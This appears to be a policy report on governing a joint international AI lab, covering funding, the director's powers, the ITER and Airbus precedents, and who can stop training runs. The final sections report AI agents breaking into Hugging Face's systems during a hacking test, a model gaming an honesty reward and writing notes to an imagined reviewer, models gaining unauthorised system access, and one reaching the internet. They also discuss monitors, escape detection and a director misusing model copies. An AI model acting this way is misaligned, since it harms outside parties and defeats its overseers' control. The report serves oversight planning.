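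A revenue-funded lab could save money to cover delays. Intelsat funded its working reserve before paying its owners, and a joint lab could build up a €1.5 billion reserve in the same way, to be released automatically when its safety staff asked for more time. Members should also give up any right to claim damages for a late model, just as Intelsat's signatories agreed not to hold it liable for late or faulty service.

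### Buying shares in AI companies instead

If a joint lab sold models, raised capital from investors and competed with private companies, governments might ask why they need one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2025 for "open global investment", under which existing companies would develop AGI and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. The companies' host governments would regulate them, perhaps very closely. Other countries could share in the profits without running a lab.

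The practical case for this model is strong because governments would not need to find tens of billions of euros or negotiate a treaty, and the companies' founders would resist it less than nationalisation. Many pension and sovereign wealth funds already own shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which have stakes in the leading AI developers. Bostrom also sees dividing power between company and state as a safeguard, because both would have to approve a dangerous project, whereas in a purely governmental lab the government could approve it alone.

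Critics object that the proposal rewards people for having started a dangerous race. Early investors in Anthropic bought in when it was worth about $1 billion, and by mid-2025 it was seeking money at a valuation of $170 billion. States that bought at the later price would get a much smaller return on each dollar. Bostrom replies that changing the rules after people have invested would be unfair, and that governments can tax extreme gains, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. The host country would collect such a tax, however, and foreign shareholders would help to pay it.

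Buying shares may also speed up the race. One suggestion is that states buy only from existing shareholders, so that no new money reaches the companies. This would only partly help, because large purchases would push up the share price, allowing the companies to raise more money from each new share they issue.

Shareholders do not bear all the harm that an AI system might cause, so giving everyone shares would not by itself make the companies careful. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making developers pay more than the damage they do. His formula for the damages owed is D = (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a multiplier above 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs, such as deception by the AI or attempts to escape its owners' control, contributed to the harm. With €1 billion of harm, M of €100 million, F of 2 and three contributing signs,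 the company would owe €8.8 billion. A company could not pay such damages for a catastrophe, so it would need insurance, which insurers might refuse to provide.

For middle powers, the hardest objection to open global investment is that it gives them little control. A state with 5% of an American AI company would receive 5% of the dividends but could not stop a release or insist on access to the company's models, and American law would limit what its shares were worth. Iran owned a stake in the Eurodif enrichment plant but received no uranium from it. Open global investment is a cheap way to share the profits of AI, but it does little for governments that want a joint lab because they fear being cut off from the models or overpowered by whoever owns them.

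## What the director may decide without the member governments

Governments that help pay for a joint lab have more say than shareholders in an American AI company, but the director makes the daily decisions, because a council that meets a few times a year cannot. The director's powers depend partly on the founding treaty and partly on what the member governments tolerate.

### The decisions of an ordinary week

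In one week, the staff of a frontier lab might hire twenty engineers, move chips from one experiment to another, sign an electricity contract, investigate a suspicious login and prepare a model for release. Most of these choices are easy to undo. If a team wastes its chips, the director can soon give them to another team, and asking the governments first would lose more time than the mistake did. But nobody can take back published weights, and a director who has promised the members a model by a certain date has a reason to judge it safe in time to meet the deadline.

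Founders could leave the director the decisions that are easy to reverse. Experts outside the director's authority should judge questions in which the director has a stake. The council would keep the decisions that commit members for years or favour some of them over others.

| Decision | Director | Committee of experts | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | All staff, apart from a few protected posts | Advises on senior scientists | Confirms the heads of security and internal audit, and must consent to their dismissal |
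| Computing time | The weekly schedule | Ranks competing requests from members' scientists | Yearly shares for training, experiments and members' own use |
| Research direction | Projects and teams | Reviews the programme each year | Long-term goals and forbidden work, such as weapons |
| Contracts | Orders within the yearly purchasing plan | Advises on technical choices | The plan itself, and any contract that brings a supplier near the weights |
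| Security | Can tighten any rule at once | Tests the defences | Must approve any loosening |
| Releases | Models that meet the council's standards | Judges whether a model meets them | The standards, and any model beyond them |

A purchasing plan works better than a spending limit on each contract. If the director needed the council's consent for every contract above €50 million, even an order for 1,000 chips at Mistral's price would require it, and a lab that replaced 100,000 chips a year would have to ask constantly.

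A research programme can't run without chips, so the council should fix the share of computing time for each use and let the director move chips between shares only up to a stated limit. Suppose the council of a lab with 400,000 chips reserved 15% of them, or 60,000, for members' own use. That is about five times what EFAI could run all year on its allowance. If the director could borrow those chips whenever the main training run fell behind, the members might never get to use them.

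### Appointing and protecting a director

The founding texts of the three organisations treat their directors differently. CERN's rules for its director come from its convention, and ITER's come from the agreement annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006). The usual length of a CERN director's term comes from CERN's *Director-General*.

| | CERN | ITER | IAEA |
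|---|---|---|---|
| Term | A "defined period", usually five years | Five years, with one extension of up to five | Four years, with no limit on renewals |
| Dismissal | The council, by the same vote as for appointment | The council, by the same vote as for appointment | No rule |
| Hiring of staff | The council, on the director's recommendation, unless it delegates the power | The director, but the council appoints senior staff on the director's proposal | The director, under the board's regulations |

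All three texts forbid the director and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. This protects a director from individual governments, but governments can still give orders together through the council, and the IAEA's director is explicitly under its board's control. ITER's director must also obey French safety law, under an exception the agreement makes to the independence rule.

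Governments can influence a director more quietly through reappointment. Sigvard Eklund served five terms at the IAEA and Hans Blix four, according to InDepthNews, and at each renewal a government could have asked for something in return. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had told the Security Council in 2003 that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were not authentic. It dropped its opposition when other governments backed him.

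Member governments can dismiss a director even if the treaty has no rule on dismissal. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty has no such rule, voted out their director, José Bustani, after the United States pressed for his removal. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had a successor. A joint lab's treaty should list the grounds for dismissal and let the director answer the charges before any vote.

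If the founders hired an existing AI company, as Forethought proposes, they would also have to protect the lab's managers from the company's shareholders. Investors who want an early release may give the chief executive instructions even if governments do not.

### How ITER's director gained authority

ITER's first directors were responsible for the reactor, including the quality of its parts, but had no authority over most of the people building it. Each member supplies its parts through a domestic agency, a separate legal entity that hires the manufacturers, and the directors could not give these agencies orders.

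Design changes therefore needed consensus, and a change that improved the reactor could raise one agency's costs. Bernard Bigot, who became director in 2015, told Nuclear Engineering International that one discussion had lasted six years without an answer, and that work had stalled because no decision was made. He blamed confusion between finding the best technical solution and deciding who would pay for it.

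The ITER Agreement requires an independent assessment of the management every two years. An American firm led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, carried out the 2013 assessment, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). The council did not publish the full report, but the summary leaked. The reviewers warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", as Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported. They called the leadership weak and found that the central staff did not think their own success depended on the agencies' success. Their 11 recommendations included replacing the director sooner, cutting the number of senior managers and drawing up a realistic schedule. They also urged the council to start acting like a board of directors.

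ITER's director and its council chair disagreed about whether the director had too little power or had failed to use it. Osamu Motojima, then the director, said that he could not always appoint the best candidates to key posts regardless of nationality. In slides for a fusion conference (Motojima, 2013), he asked the council for more authority. Robert Iotti, who chaired the council from 2014, replied that Motojima had the power to make such appointments but had not always resisted political pressure. Both accounts are plausible, because the ITER agreement tells the director to hire on merit and also to spread posts among the members in line with their contributions. Iotti conceded to Science (2014) that the members had accepted the project's inefficiencies when they designed it.

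An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, with little effect. By 2014 an American senator was threatening to eliminate a $150 million contribution. ITER (2014) announced that the council had unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation.

Bigot agreed to run ITER only on condition that he have full authority over it, as he wrote in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*. The council empowered him to make technical and financial decisions for the whole project. He created an executive project board of his own managers and the heads of the domestic agencies, and joint teams that mixed their staff. According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, an agency head who disagreed with him about a change had to persuade the council, which would settle the dispute within a short time limit. Previously, an objection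 had stopped a change until everyone agreed.

The members also created a reserve fund, which the project had lacked when Bigot arrived. The fund could compensate an agency for a costly change, so its engineers no longer had to oppose a better design to protect their budget. A joint AI lab could use the same arrangement where national agencies run the data centres that members contribute. Otherwise an agency might refuse to install new equipment because it would have to pay for it.

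Part of the improvement was that Bigot was candid about the schedule. A year into the job, he called the earlier plan for a first test by 2020 and full fusion by 2023 "totally unrealistic", Nuclear Engineering International reported. He moved the dates to 2025 and 2035. He later said in Science Business' *ITER chief* that the project had reached 32 milestones on time, though he was judging his own management.

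The reform did not change the treaty, so the agencies still belonged to the members and ordered the parts. A director also cannot force a parliament to provide funds. In the same interview, Bigot warned that the project would take years to recover if the United States did not supply its components on time.

The current start date of 2034 is nine years later than Bigot's, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the planners chose to begin with a more complete machine. But the faulty chamber sections and cracked cooling pipes that engineers reported in 2022 fell within the director's new authority. Claessens (2022), a former head of communications at ITER, alleged serious mismanagement and said that discussions had confirmed the French nuclear regulator's concerns. He is a critic and gives only one side of the dispute, but the regulator had held up the next stage of assembly. That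 regulator, which neither the director nor the council controlled, was the effective check on him. A new director can admit to problems more easily than the one who presided over them, and the organisation announced lengthy repairs in November 2022, a month after Pietro Barabaschi succeeded Bigot.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European lab with a strong executive from the start. Its executive director would oversee four other directors, for research, infrastructure, security and operations, and could appoint, overrule and dismiss them. This would give one person final authority, unlike at Airbus's parent company, which once had two chief executives at once, one French and one German.

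The executive director would answer to a Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country and perhaps a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission. The board would appoint and could replace the director, receive quarterly reports, and approve major decisions about training larger models and distributing them. It would have no say in daily operations, but managers would need its permission to add layers of hierarchy. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists for the board because AI is already political, and they think a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence.

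The proposal gives several reasons for keeping governments out of daily decisions. Countries that controlled research funding might favour projects that help their own industries. According to the proposal, political interference damaged the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council, and DARPA, the American defence agency whose funding methods the lab would borrow, performed worse as its bureaucracy grew. The proposal also argues that public bodies often audit small expenses closely while nobody has to explain why a programme began. ITER's six-year discussion supports this case. DARPA's record is weaker support for giving the director a free hand over releases, because DARPA does not run a service for the public.

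Two expert boards would advise the representatives. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the lab's most strategic decisions and publish part of its findings. It would also write a plan specifying which extra checks begin when models reach particular abilities. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the representatives' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of specialists outside the executive director's authority, would advise on larger models and releases and audit the lab's safety rules.

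This design has some gaps. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules and also audit whether they are followed, so it might be slow to notice that the rules themselves were inadequate. The representatives would approve only "significant" decisions, and the plan does not specify who decides what is significant. The director of security could also be fired for reporting a breach that the executive director wanted to hide, unless the representatives had to approve the dismissal.

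### A director the members cannot control

A council can have the legal power to dismiss a director and still be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board members who had removed him lost their seats. A joint lab's staff could make the same threat, since private companies would hire them.

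Staff can also check a bad director by walking out, but AI could weaken that check. Researchers at Forethought warned in 2025 that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that very capable AI might do the work instead. A director could set thousands of copies of an unreleased model to search for weaknesses in members' computer networks, or to work out how to divide the council. The council might not find out, because most of its information about the lab comes from the director.

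This danger grows as models take over engineers' work, though it seems remote while a lab needs hundreds of engineers to keep its models running and its director has no police or army. A director can have authority over the work without controlling what the council learns, so guarding against the danger need not mean weakening the director, whose powers ITER's experience seems to call for strengthening. ITER's members could let Bigot settle technical disputes while an independent assessor kept full access to his staff and records.

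Reserved powers are decisions that the treaty does not let the director make. For a joint lab, they might include using models for military or intelligence work, loosening security, and changing whose instructions the models are trained to put first. A director could ignore a written list, so the lab's computers should block these actions unless someone the director cannot dismiss has also approved them.

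Inspectors would tell the council whether the director was keeping to the list. Like ITER's assessor, they should report only to the council, but a visit every two years, as at ITER, is far too rare for an AI lab. A joint lab could keep permanent inspectors on site to read the record of who used the strongest models and for what. The neglect of ITER's 2011 review suggests that access alone is not enough. The council should have to answer the inspectors' findings in writing by a fixed date, and publish whatever doesn't endanger security.

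A short term gives a director less time to build up loyal staff. A five-year term that began when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would last until March 2028, and the job would have changed almost completely by then. A director limited to a single term of three or four years would also not need to seek governments' support for reappointment. But the lab would more often have a less experienced director, and possibly one already looking for a job at a competitor.

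Outside evaluators test the models. They need access to versions without safety filters, because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that a thief or an insider could still use. They should send their results to the council and the director at the same time. Petropoulos and colleagues would add whistleblower protections and disclosure of the abilities and goals of models still in training.

### Who decides on a new model

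Petropoulos and colleagues say the lab could distribute a model by publishing its weights, licensing them to vetted firms, or keeping them and selling the model's answers through an online service. They would have the lab move from the first method towards the last as models became more dangerous. Founders could divide the powers over each method between the director and the member governments.

| Step | Who checks | Who decides | If nobody decides in time |
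|---|---|---|---|
| Online service, model within the council's standard | Outside evaluators, then the expert committee | Director | The director may release it |
| Online service, model beyond the standard | Outside evaluators, then the expert committee | Council | No release |
| Licensing weights to firms | The same, plus inspectors who test each firm's security | Council | No release |
| Publishing weights | The same as for an online service | Council, by its highest majority for releases | No release |
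| Withdrawing a service | Nobody beforehand | Director, or the council by a smaller majority | The service continues |

Suppose the council has agreed that the lab may offer any model that completes fewer than 40 of 100 hacking tasks. On 1 February the director submits a new model, hoping to sell it from 1 March. The evaluators receive it with and without its filters and report on 22 February. If it completed 30 tasks, the committee confirms that it meets the standard, and the director may release it on 1 March without asking any government.

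In fact it completes 55. The committee recommends an online service that refuses hacking requests, and the council has until 15 March to vote. A two-week delay would cost the sales-funded lab in the earlier example roughly €115 million, so the director will want a quick answer. But the director cannot shorten the tests or reclassify the model. If the vote fails, the director can propose the service again with stronger safeguards.

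Suppose the council approves the service and users then find a way around the refusals. The director can switch the service off the same afternoon, but the committee must confirm the repair before the service resumes. The power to withdraw a product is separate from the power to stop a training run, which affects far more of the members' investment.

A dishonest director could submit a weaker model for testing than the one the lab intended to sell. Inspectors could prevent this by computing a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights when the tests began and again at release, since any change to the weights would alter the fingerprint.

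The procedure also has to cover the lab's own use of a model. By 1 February the staff may already have been using the new model for weeks to write code and plan experiments, with fewer restrictions than any customer would face. A director could also misuse the model without releasing it. The evaluators should therefore test the model before staff start using it, and the council should set a standard for internal use too.

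## Running the lab as a company: the Franco-German disputes at Airbus

Founders who want a strong director could also run the lab as a company, whose managers answer to shareholders and customers instead of a council. Airbus, the obvious precedent, grew out of a political bargain between France and West Germany and now delivers more airliners than any other manufacturer. But the two governments took more than forty years to withdraw from its management, and the company made one of its costliest mistakes while they were still sharing out the top jobs.

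### A partnership, then a merger

France and West Germany set up Airbus in 1970 as a partnership of national aircraft firms, and Spanish and British firms joined later. The partnership had a single sales team, but the firms designed and made the parts in their own factories and kept their own accounts. Each firm was therefore both an owner of Airbus and one of its suppliers.

By the 1990s the French and German firms each held 37.9% of Airbus, the British firm 20% and the Spanish firm 4.2%. If the French firm had overcharged the partnership by $10 million, it would have lost $3.79 million as an owner and kept $6.21 million. The Spanish firm would have kept $9.58 million. Members that rented their data centres to a joint lab would have the same incentive to overcharge, and the incentive would be stronger the smaller their stake.

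In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish firms merged into one company, EADS, later renamed Airbus, according to The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012). The merger removed most of the reason to overcharge, but the founders still balanced the two main nationalities. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each pair, so nobody above the chief executives was neutral if they disagreed. The French and German shareholdings were also nearly equal. At the end of 2011 the French state held about 15% and its ally Lagardère 7.5%, while the carmaker Daimler represented German interests with 22.35%, according to CBS News' *German government to take stake in plane maker EADS*.

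### How the A380's wiring failed

The A380, a double-decker, was the merged company's first big project and the largest passenger aircraft in the world. French factories made the nose, German ones fuselage sections, British ones the wings and Spanish ones the tail. Workers in Toulouse joined the sections, and pilots flew the aircraft to Hamburg for its cabin and paint and then back to Toulouse for delivery, as the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* describes. Each aircraft contained about 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006).

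Engineers checked that everything fitted with a digital mock-up, a shared three-dimensional computer model of the whole aircraft. Noël Forgeard, then head of Airbus, asked every site to design in the same software, Catia 5. The French and British offices used it, but the German and Spanish ones kept the older Catia 4, and engineers in Hamburg could not add their wiring changes to the common mock-up, according to Shelley in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*. Tom Williams, who later took charge of production, said the Germans had also entered their work in ways that distorted the model, according to The Seattle Times.

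A wire has to be long enough to follow every bend on its route, so an engineer working from an outdated picture of the surrounding structure will order the wrong length. When production began in mid-2004, some wires were too short to connect the main fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to bend where the design required. Workers rewired the first aircraft by hand. By late 2006, more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg were in Toulouse helping them.

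In October 2006 Airbus announced a third delay to the A380, which put the aircraft two years behind schedule. Airbus blamed the mock-up and admitted that in June it had underestimated the remaining work, according to domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006). It now planned to deliver one aircraft in 2007, 13 in 2008, 25 in 2009 and 45 in 2010, but it delivered one, 12, 10 and 18. The delays cost EADS about €5 billion in lost profit, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*, and FedEx cancelled its order and turned to Boeing.

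### Why nobody stopped it

Managers knew that Hamburg was using older software and let this continue. *Not many people get a chance to make a $2 Billion mistake* (2006), a blog post that quotes a press report, gives several reasons. Some engineers in Hamburg wanted to switch but got too little support from headquarters in Toulouse. A consultant who had worked with them said that "nobody in upper management wanted to get their hands dirty", because new software takes time and money. The old system also needed more labour, which protected jobs in Hamburg.

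Nationality made each of these problems harder to fix. Managers in Hamburg could treat an order from Toulouse as a French demand, and a German manager who reported the fault risked losing work to France. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding the problem to save jobs, though he had an interest in protecting French jobs. A fight at the top over control of EADS peaked in the summer of 2006, just as the wiring needed attention. Airbus had three chief executives that year. One of them, Christian Streiff, an outsider who left after about three months, blamed the failure partly on the company's incomplete integration.

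The national split at Airbus probably did more to prolong the fault than to create it. A German engineer who worked on the recovery told Kingsley-Jones of FlightGlobal that tests and airlines' requests had forced many more changes than expected, and that Airbus was customising cabins while still increasing production. A company with one nationality can also fail this way. Boeing's factories fell into chaos in 1997 and 1998, and its 787 was more than three years late. But Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* notes that Boeing dismissed the head of its airliner business within four months, and that his successor soon had the factory crisis under control.

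A joint lab would face a similar risk if teams in several countries wrote the software for a training run. If one team converted text into numbers with an old version of a program while another wrote the training code for a new version, the computers would run normally but the model would learn from garbled text, perhaps for weeks. The director should be able to impose common tools on every site, and automatic checks should compare what one team sends with what the next receives.

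### Withdrawing the governments from management

In July 2007 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, agreed to end the paired posts. Louis Gallois of France became the sole chief executive and Rüdiger Grube of Germany the sole chairman. One person could now settle a dispute between the Hamburg and Toulouse sites, although nationality still influenced who got the job.

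The governments' vetoes lasted longer. In October 2012 German opposition ended a planned merger between EADS and the British defence company BAE Systems. Daimler and Lagardère had also made clear that they wanted to sell their shares, according to FlightGlobal. That December the states and the main shareholders agreed on new rules, which the other shareholders approved in March 2013.

Under the terms listed in Airbus (2012), France and Germany would each hold about 12% of the company and Spain about 4%, and no other shareholder could hold more than 15%. France put its surplus 3% into a Dutch foundation without voting rights (DW, *New EADS shareholdings*, 2012). At least eight of the 12 directors, besides the chairman and the chief executive, had to be independent, and no shareholder or group of directors kept a veto.

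The three states can still defend these rules against change. If any one of them asks, all three must vote against changes to certain provisions. If holders of 70% of the shares voted at a meeting, the states' combined 28% would be 40% of the votes cast, enough to defeat any resolution that needs a two-thirds majority. Founders of a joint lab could copy this arrangement, which lets governments protect a company's constitution without giving them a say in its products.

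### Keeping defence work under national control

France and Germany refused to let an ordinary board control their most sensitive military work, so the 2012 agreement put it in "national defence companies", subsidiaries that hold the assets each country considers vital. Each government must approve three outside directors of its subsidiary, two of whom also sit on the main board. Between them, the two governments therefore approve a third of the main board.

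France's protected work includes ballistic missiles, and the French state may buy that business if an outsider acquires too large a share of the group. The agreement gave Spain no subsidiary for protected work. Spain relies on its 4% stake, its right of first refusal on the other two states' shares and its place in the voting pact.

A joint lab could similarly put military work in national subsidiaries, but the separation would be weaker. A missile factory can operate without the airliner business, whereas a military AI model would probably be adapted from the lab's general model and would soon be outdated if the main company stopped supplying new versions. Governments would therefore need guaranteed access to each new general model, and the other members would have to accept not seeing what those governments did with it.

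### Sharing the risk through launch loans

European governments gave Airbus launch loans, which it repaid through a levy on each aircraft. A 1992 agreement between Europe and the United States limited these loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost.

Suppose governments lend €3 billion and charge €5 million per aircraft. Leaving interest aside, they recover their money after 600 deliveries and profit from each later one if the levy continues. If Airbus delivers only 250, they get back €1.25 billion and lose the rest. Airbus delivered 251 A380s before it ended production in 2021. When it announced that decision, about €600 million of Germany's roughly €940 million loan was still outstanding.

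The loans let Airbus attempt aircraft that banks might have refused to finance, but they also reduced what the company lost if a project failed. The United States complained that the loans were subsidies, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The two sides suspended their tariffs in 2021. The organisation's subsidy rules cover goods, so a rival would find it harder to use them against a lab that sold access to models online. An American government could still impose tariffs without relying on those rules.

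A lab would have to repay government loans from its revenue instead of per unit sold. For example, governments could lend it €1.5 billion, the price of running Juijn and colleagues' 400,000 chips for three months, in return for 20% of the new model's sales. At sales of €8 billion a year, the lab would repay the loan in about 11 months. If a competitor's better model ended those sales after six months, the governments would recover only €0.8 billion. Airlines buy a successful aircraft for decades, so its lenders can still be repaid if early sales are slow. Taking a smaller percentage of all the lab's sales would spread the risk over several models.

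### Testing the case for an "Airbus for AI"

The policy brief *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each country name a "national entity", which could be a company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. Together the entities would train the basic models, pool computing power and sell through one service. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own country, much as national airlines fly aircraft from a common manufacturer.

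The brief advises founders to start with four labs instead of twenty, let managers put customers' needs ahead of political favour, and avoid permanent national quotas. It also recommends clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails. The advice is sensible, and much of it would have helped Airbus.

A ban on quotas may not last, however. Hamburg had filled in part of the River Elbe to make room for the Airbus plant, which employed thousands of people. After the wiring crisis, the president of Emirates, the largest A380 customer, thought reorganising production could make aircraft 20% to 30% cheaper. Gallois nevertheless hinted to the German works council that he understood what moving work from Hamburg to Toulouse would mean, and its leader took this as a promise that A380 work would stay in Hamburg. A national entity within the lab that had its own data centre and a supportive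 minister could defend its share of the work in the same way.

Tan and colleagues also praise dividing work by country as efficient, and they mention the A380 failure only briefly. They expect member countries to specialise in stages such as training, evaluation and adaptation. Dividing the work this way may be easier than dividing the work on an aircraft, because one team can pass a finished model to the next as a file. But a team that adapts a model often finds faults that only the team that trained it can repair, so putting the two teams in different countries could slow the work.

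Airbus also had more time to find buyers than a lab would. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974, and in the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year without an order while governments kept supporting it. An AI model that went unsold for a year would be obsolete. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that aircraft programmes last decades while AI companies release products every few months.

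Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies have different customers from airliner makers. In the 1960s, airliner makers sold to a few airlines and armed forces, many of them close to governments, so a state could help guarantee demand. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and a great many firms. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to help mainly by paying for computing power, talent and models, although they also suggest encouraging public services to use the lab's products. National loyalty is unlikely to create enough demand. In mid-2025, the chatbot made by the French company Mistral had less than 4% of the market in France.

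Unlike the young Airbus, which could not copy a Boeing, a new lab can start from models whose weights other developers have published. The brief estimates that ten people could produce a first product in three months with 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000. That is only about 46 chips running continuously, so the project would be a cheap way to find out whether the national entities can work together. It wouldn't show whether they would stay together when a single training run cost $1 billion and each had to give up work to another.

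### The failure of the joint fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European fighter jet with accompanying drones, tested whether France and Germany had learned to build aircraft together. They launched it in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was expected to cost €80–100 billion. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation agreed in 2019 that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus would lead work on the drones and the "combat cloud", the network connecting the aircraft.

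Once Spain had joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries. Dassault wanted effective control of the fighter, while Airbus and German industry objected to having less influence over decisions. The companies also fought over patents. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* cites German television reports that Dassault refused to give Airbus sensitive information. In March 2026 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, said Airbus was the one breaking the original agreement, according to AFP's *France's Dassault accuses Airbus of sabotaging European aircraft project* (2026). Mediation failed that spring, and on 8 June the French and German governments announced the end of the joint fighter. Work on the combat cloud will continue.

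France and Germany could not make Airbus and Dassault agree, even though governments are the only buyers of fighter jets. Each country now owns about a tenth of Airbus, and both gave up their vetoes in 2013, so they had little direct power over its management. Airbus held 46% of Dassault Aviation in 2012, but this had not given it much power over Dassault either. As part of the reforms, Airbus promised to consult the French state before voting those shares.

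The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in November that governments were not to blame. He also said that the partners had at first paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts, which was partly the governments' job. The two countries also had different needs, since France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany wanted neither. Trappier rejected the idea of building two jets, so the companies' quarrel became harder to separate from the governments'.

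Germany has not yet chosen a replacement. Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to dpa's *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). Germany could support a new European project led by Airbus, or join the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing. Those three countries spent years on their contracts and might have to reopen them to admit Germany, and Pistorius acknowledges that the resulting delay might be unacceptable to everyone.

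France has also refused to sell sensitive fighter technology. The United Arab Emirates was reportedly ready to put about €3.5 billion into the next version of France's Rafale in return for access to it. According to Defence24's *France refused to share Rafale F5 secrets*, the talks collapsed, and the agreement the two countries reached in October 2026 does not include the broad technology transfers the Emirates had wanted.

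The merger and later reforms seem to have solved much of the old problem inside Airbus, where one management can now overrule both countries' engineers. The FCAS fighter project had no such management, because Airbus and Dassault remained separate companies that kept their own technology. Tan and colleagues leave open whether their lab should be a full merger or a looser federation, and the FCAS experience is evidence for a merger. If Mistral and Cohere joined a federation but remained competitors, each would have good reason to hold back its best training methods. A lab that hired its own researchers and owned everything they developed, as EFAI might, would avoid that conflict, but its founders would have to persuade the national companies to give up the staff or technology that makes them valuable.

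## Who can stop a training run

The founders of a joint lab need to agree before a training run begins who can stop it and who can restart it, because the lab might have to stop it within hours. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments can take much longer to resolve a disagreement. France and Germany argued over their joint fighter for years before they ended it.

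### What stopping means

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue from that moment. To pause a run, operators save a checkpoint and halt the chips. They can resume weeks later or go back to an older checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, a model in reinforcement learning began writing notes to a "reviewer" that did not appear in its tasks. The model was also adding more and more caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits and continued from a checkpoint saved before the habits appeared.

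The costs below assume €15,000 per chip per year, as in the estimates for the European lab.

| Form of stop | How fast it works | What it costs | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with a checkpoint | Minutes | About €4 million a day for 100,000 idle chips | Theft of the checkpoint |
| Permanent end | Minutes to halt, longer to delete every checkpoint | All the computing so far, up to about €400 million for three months on 100,000 chips | Repeating the run elsewhere with the same methods |
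| Ban on release | At once | Lost sales, or €250 million a month in the example of a sales-funded lab | Theft, escape and the lab's own use of the model |
| Cutting the power | Seconds | Work since the last checkpoint, other services on the same machines and perhaps some equipment | Copies running elsewhere |

A lab can resume a cancelled training run until it deletes the checkpoints, but deleting them destroys evidence that investigators may need. A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because agents can do harm while a lab is still testing them.

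If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, cutting the power to 100,000 chips loses at most an hour's work, worth about €170,000. The site's other users, such as a hospital that relies on one of the lab's older models, lose the most. Cutting the power makes sense as an emergency measure when the operators no longer trust their software or the members no longer trust the operators.

### The director and the safety staff

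The people running the machines learn of problems first and can act immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026.

| Company and month | Evidence | What stopped, and for how long | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks appeared faster than staff could check them | Changes to training tasks, for about a month | Each repaired task had to pass a new review |
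| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Stricter isolation and monitoring, with smaller runs first |
| Anthropic, after July | Models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests | Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | A program that detects escape attempts; some tasks still await manual review |
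| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training of the most capable models, for 11 days | Tests in which agents tried to escape, followed by repairs |

The OpenAI entries for the summer come from the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and those for September come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The companies made all these decisions themselves. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the American government that it would delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

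OpenAI did not publish the total cost of its summer pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4–15 million for just the computing used to investigate the break-in. The new safeguards also have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

OpenAI also wrote a rule for future emergencies. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A joint lab could give its safety officer the same rule and the power to stop a run without the director's consent. The officer would need protection from dismissal, since a pause may make the director miss a deadline.

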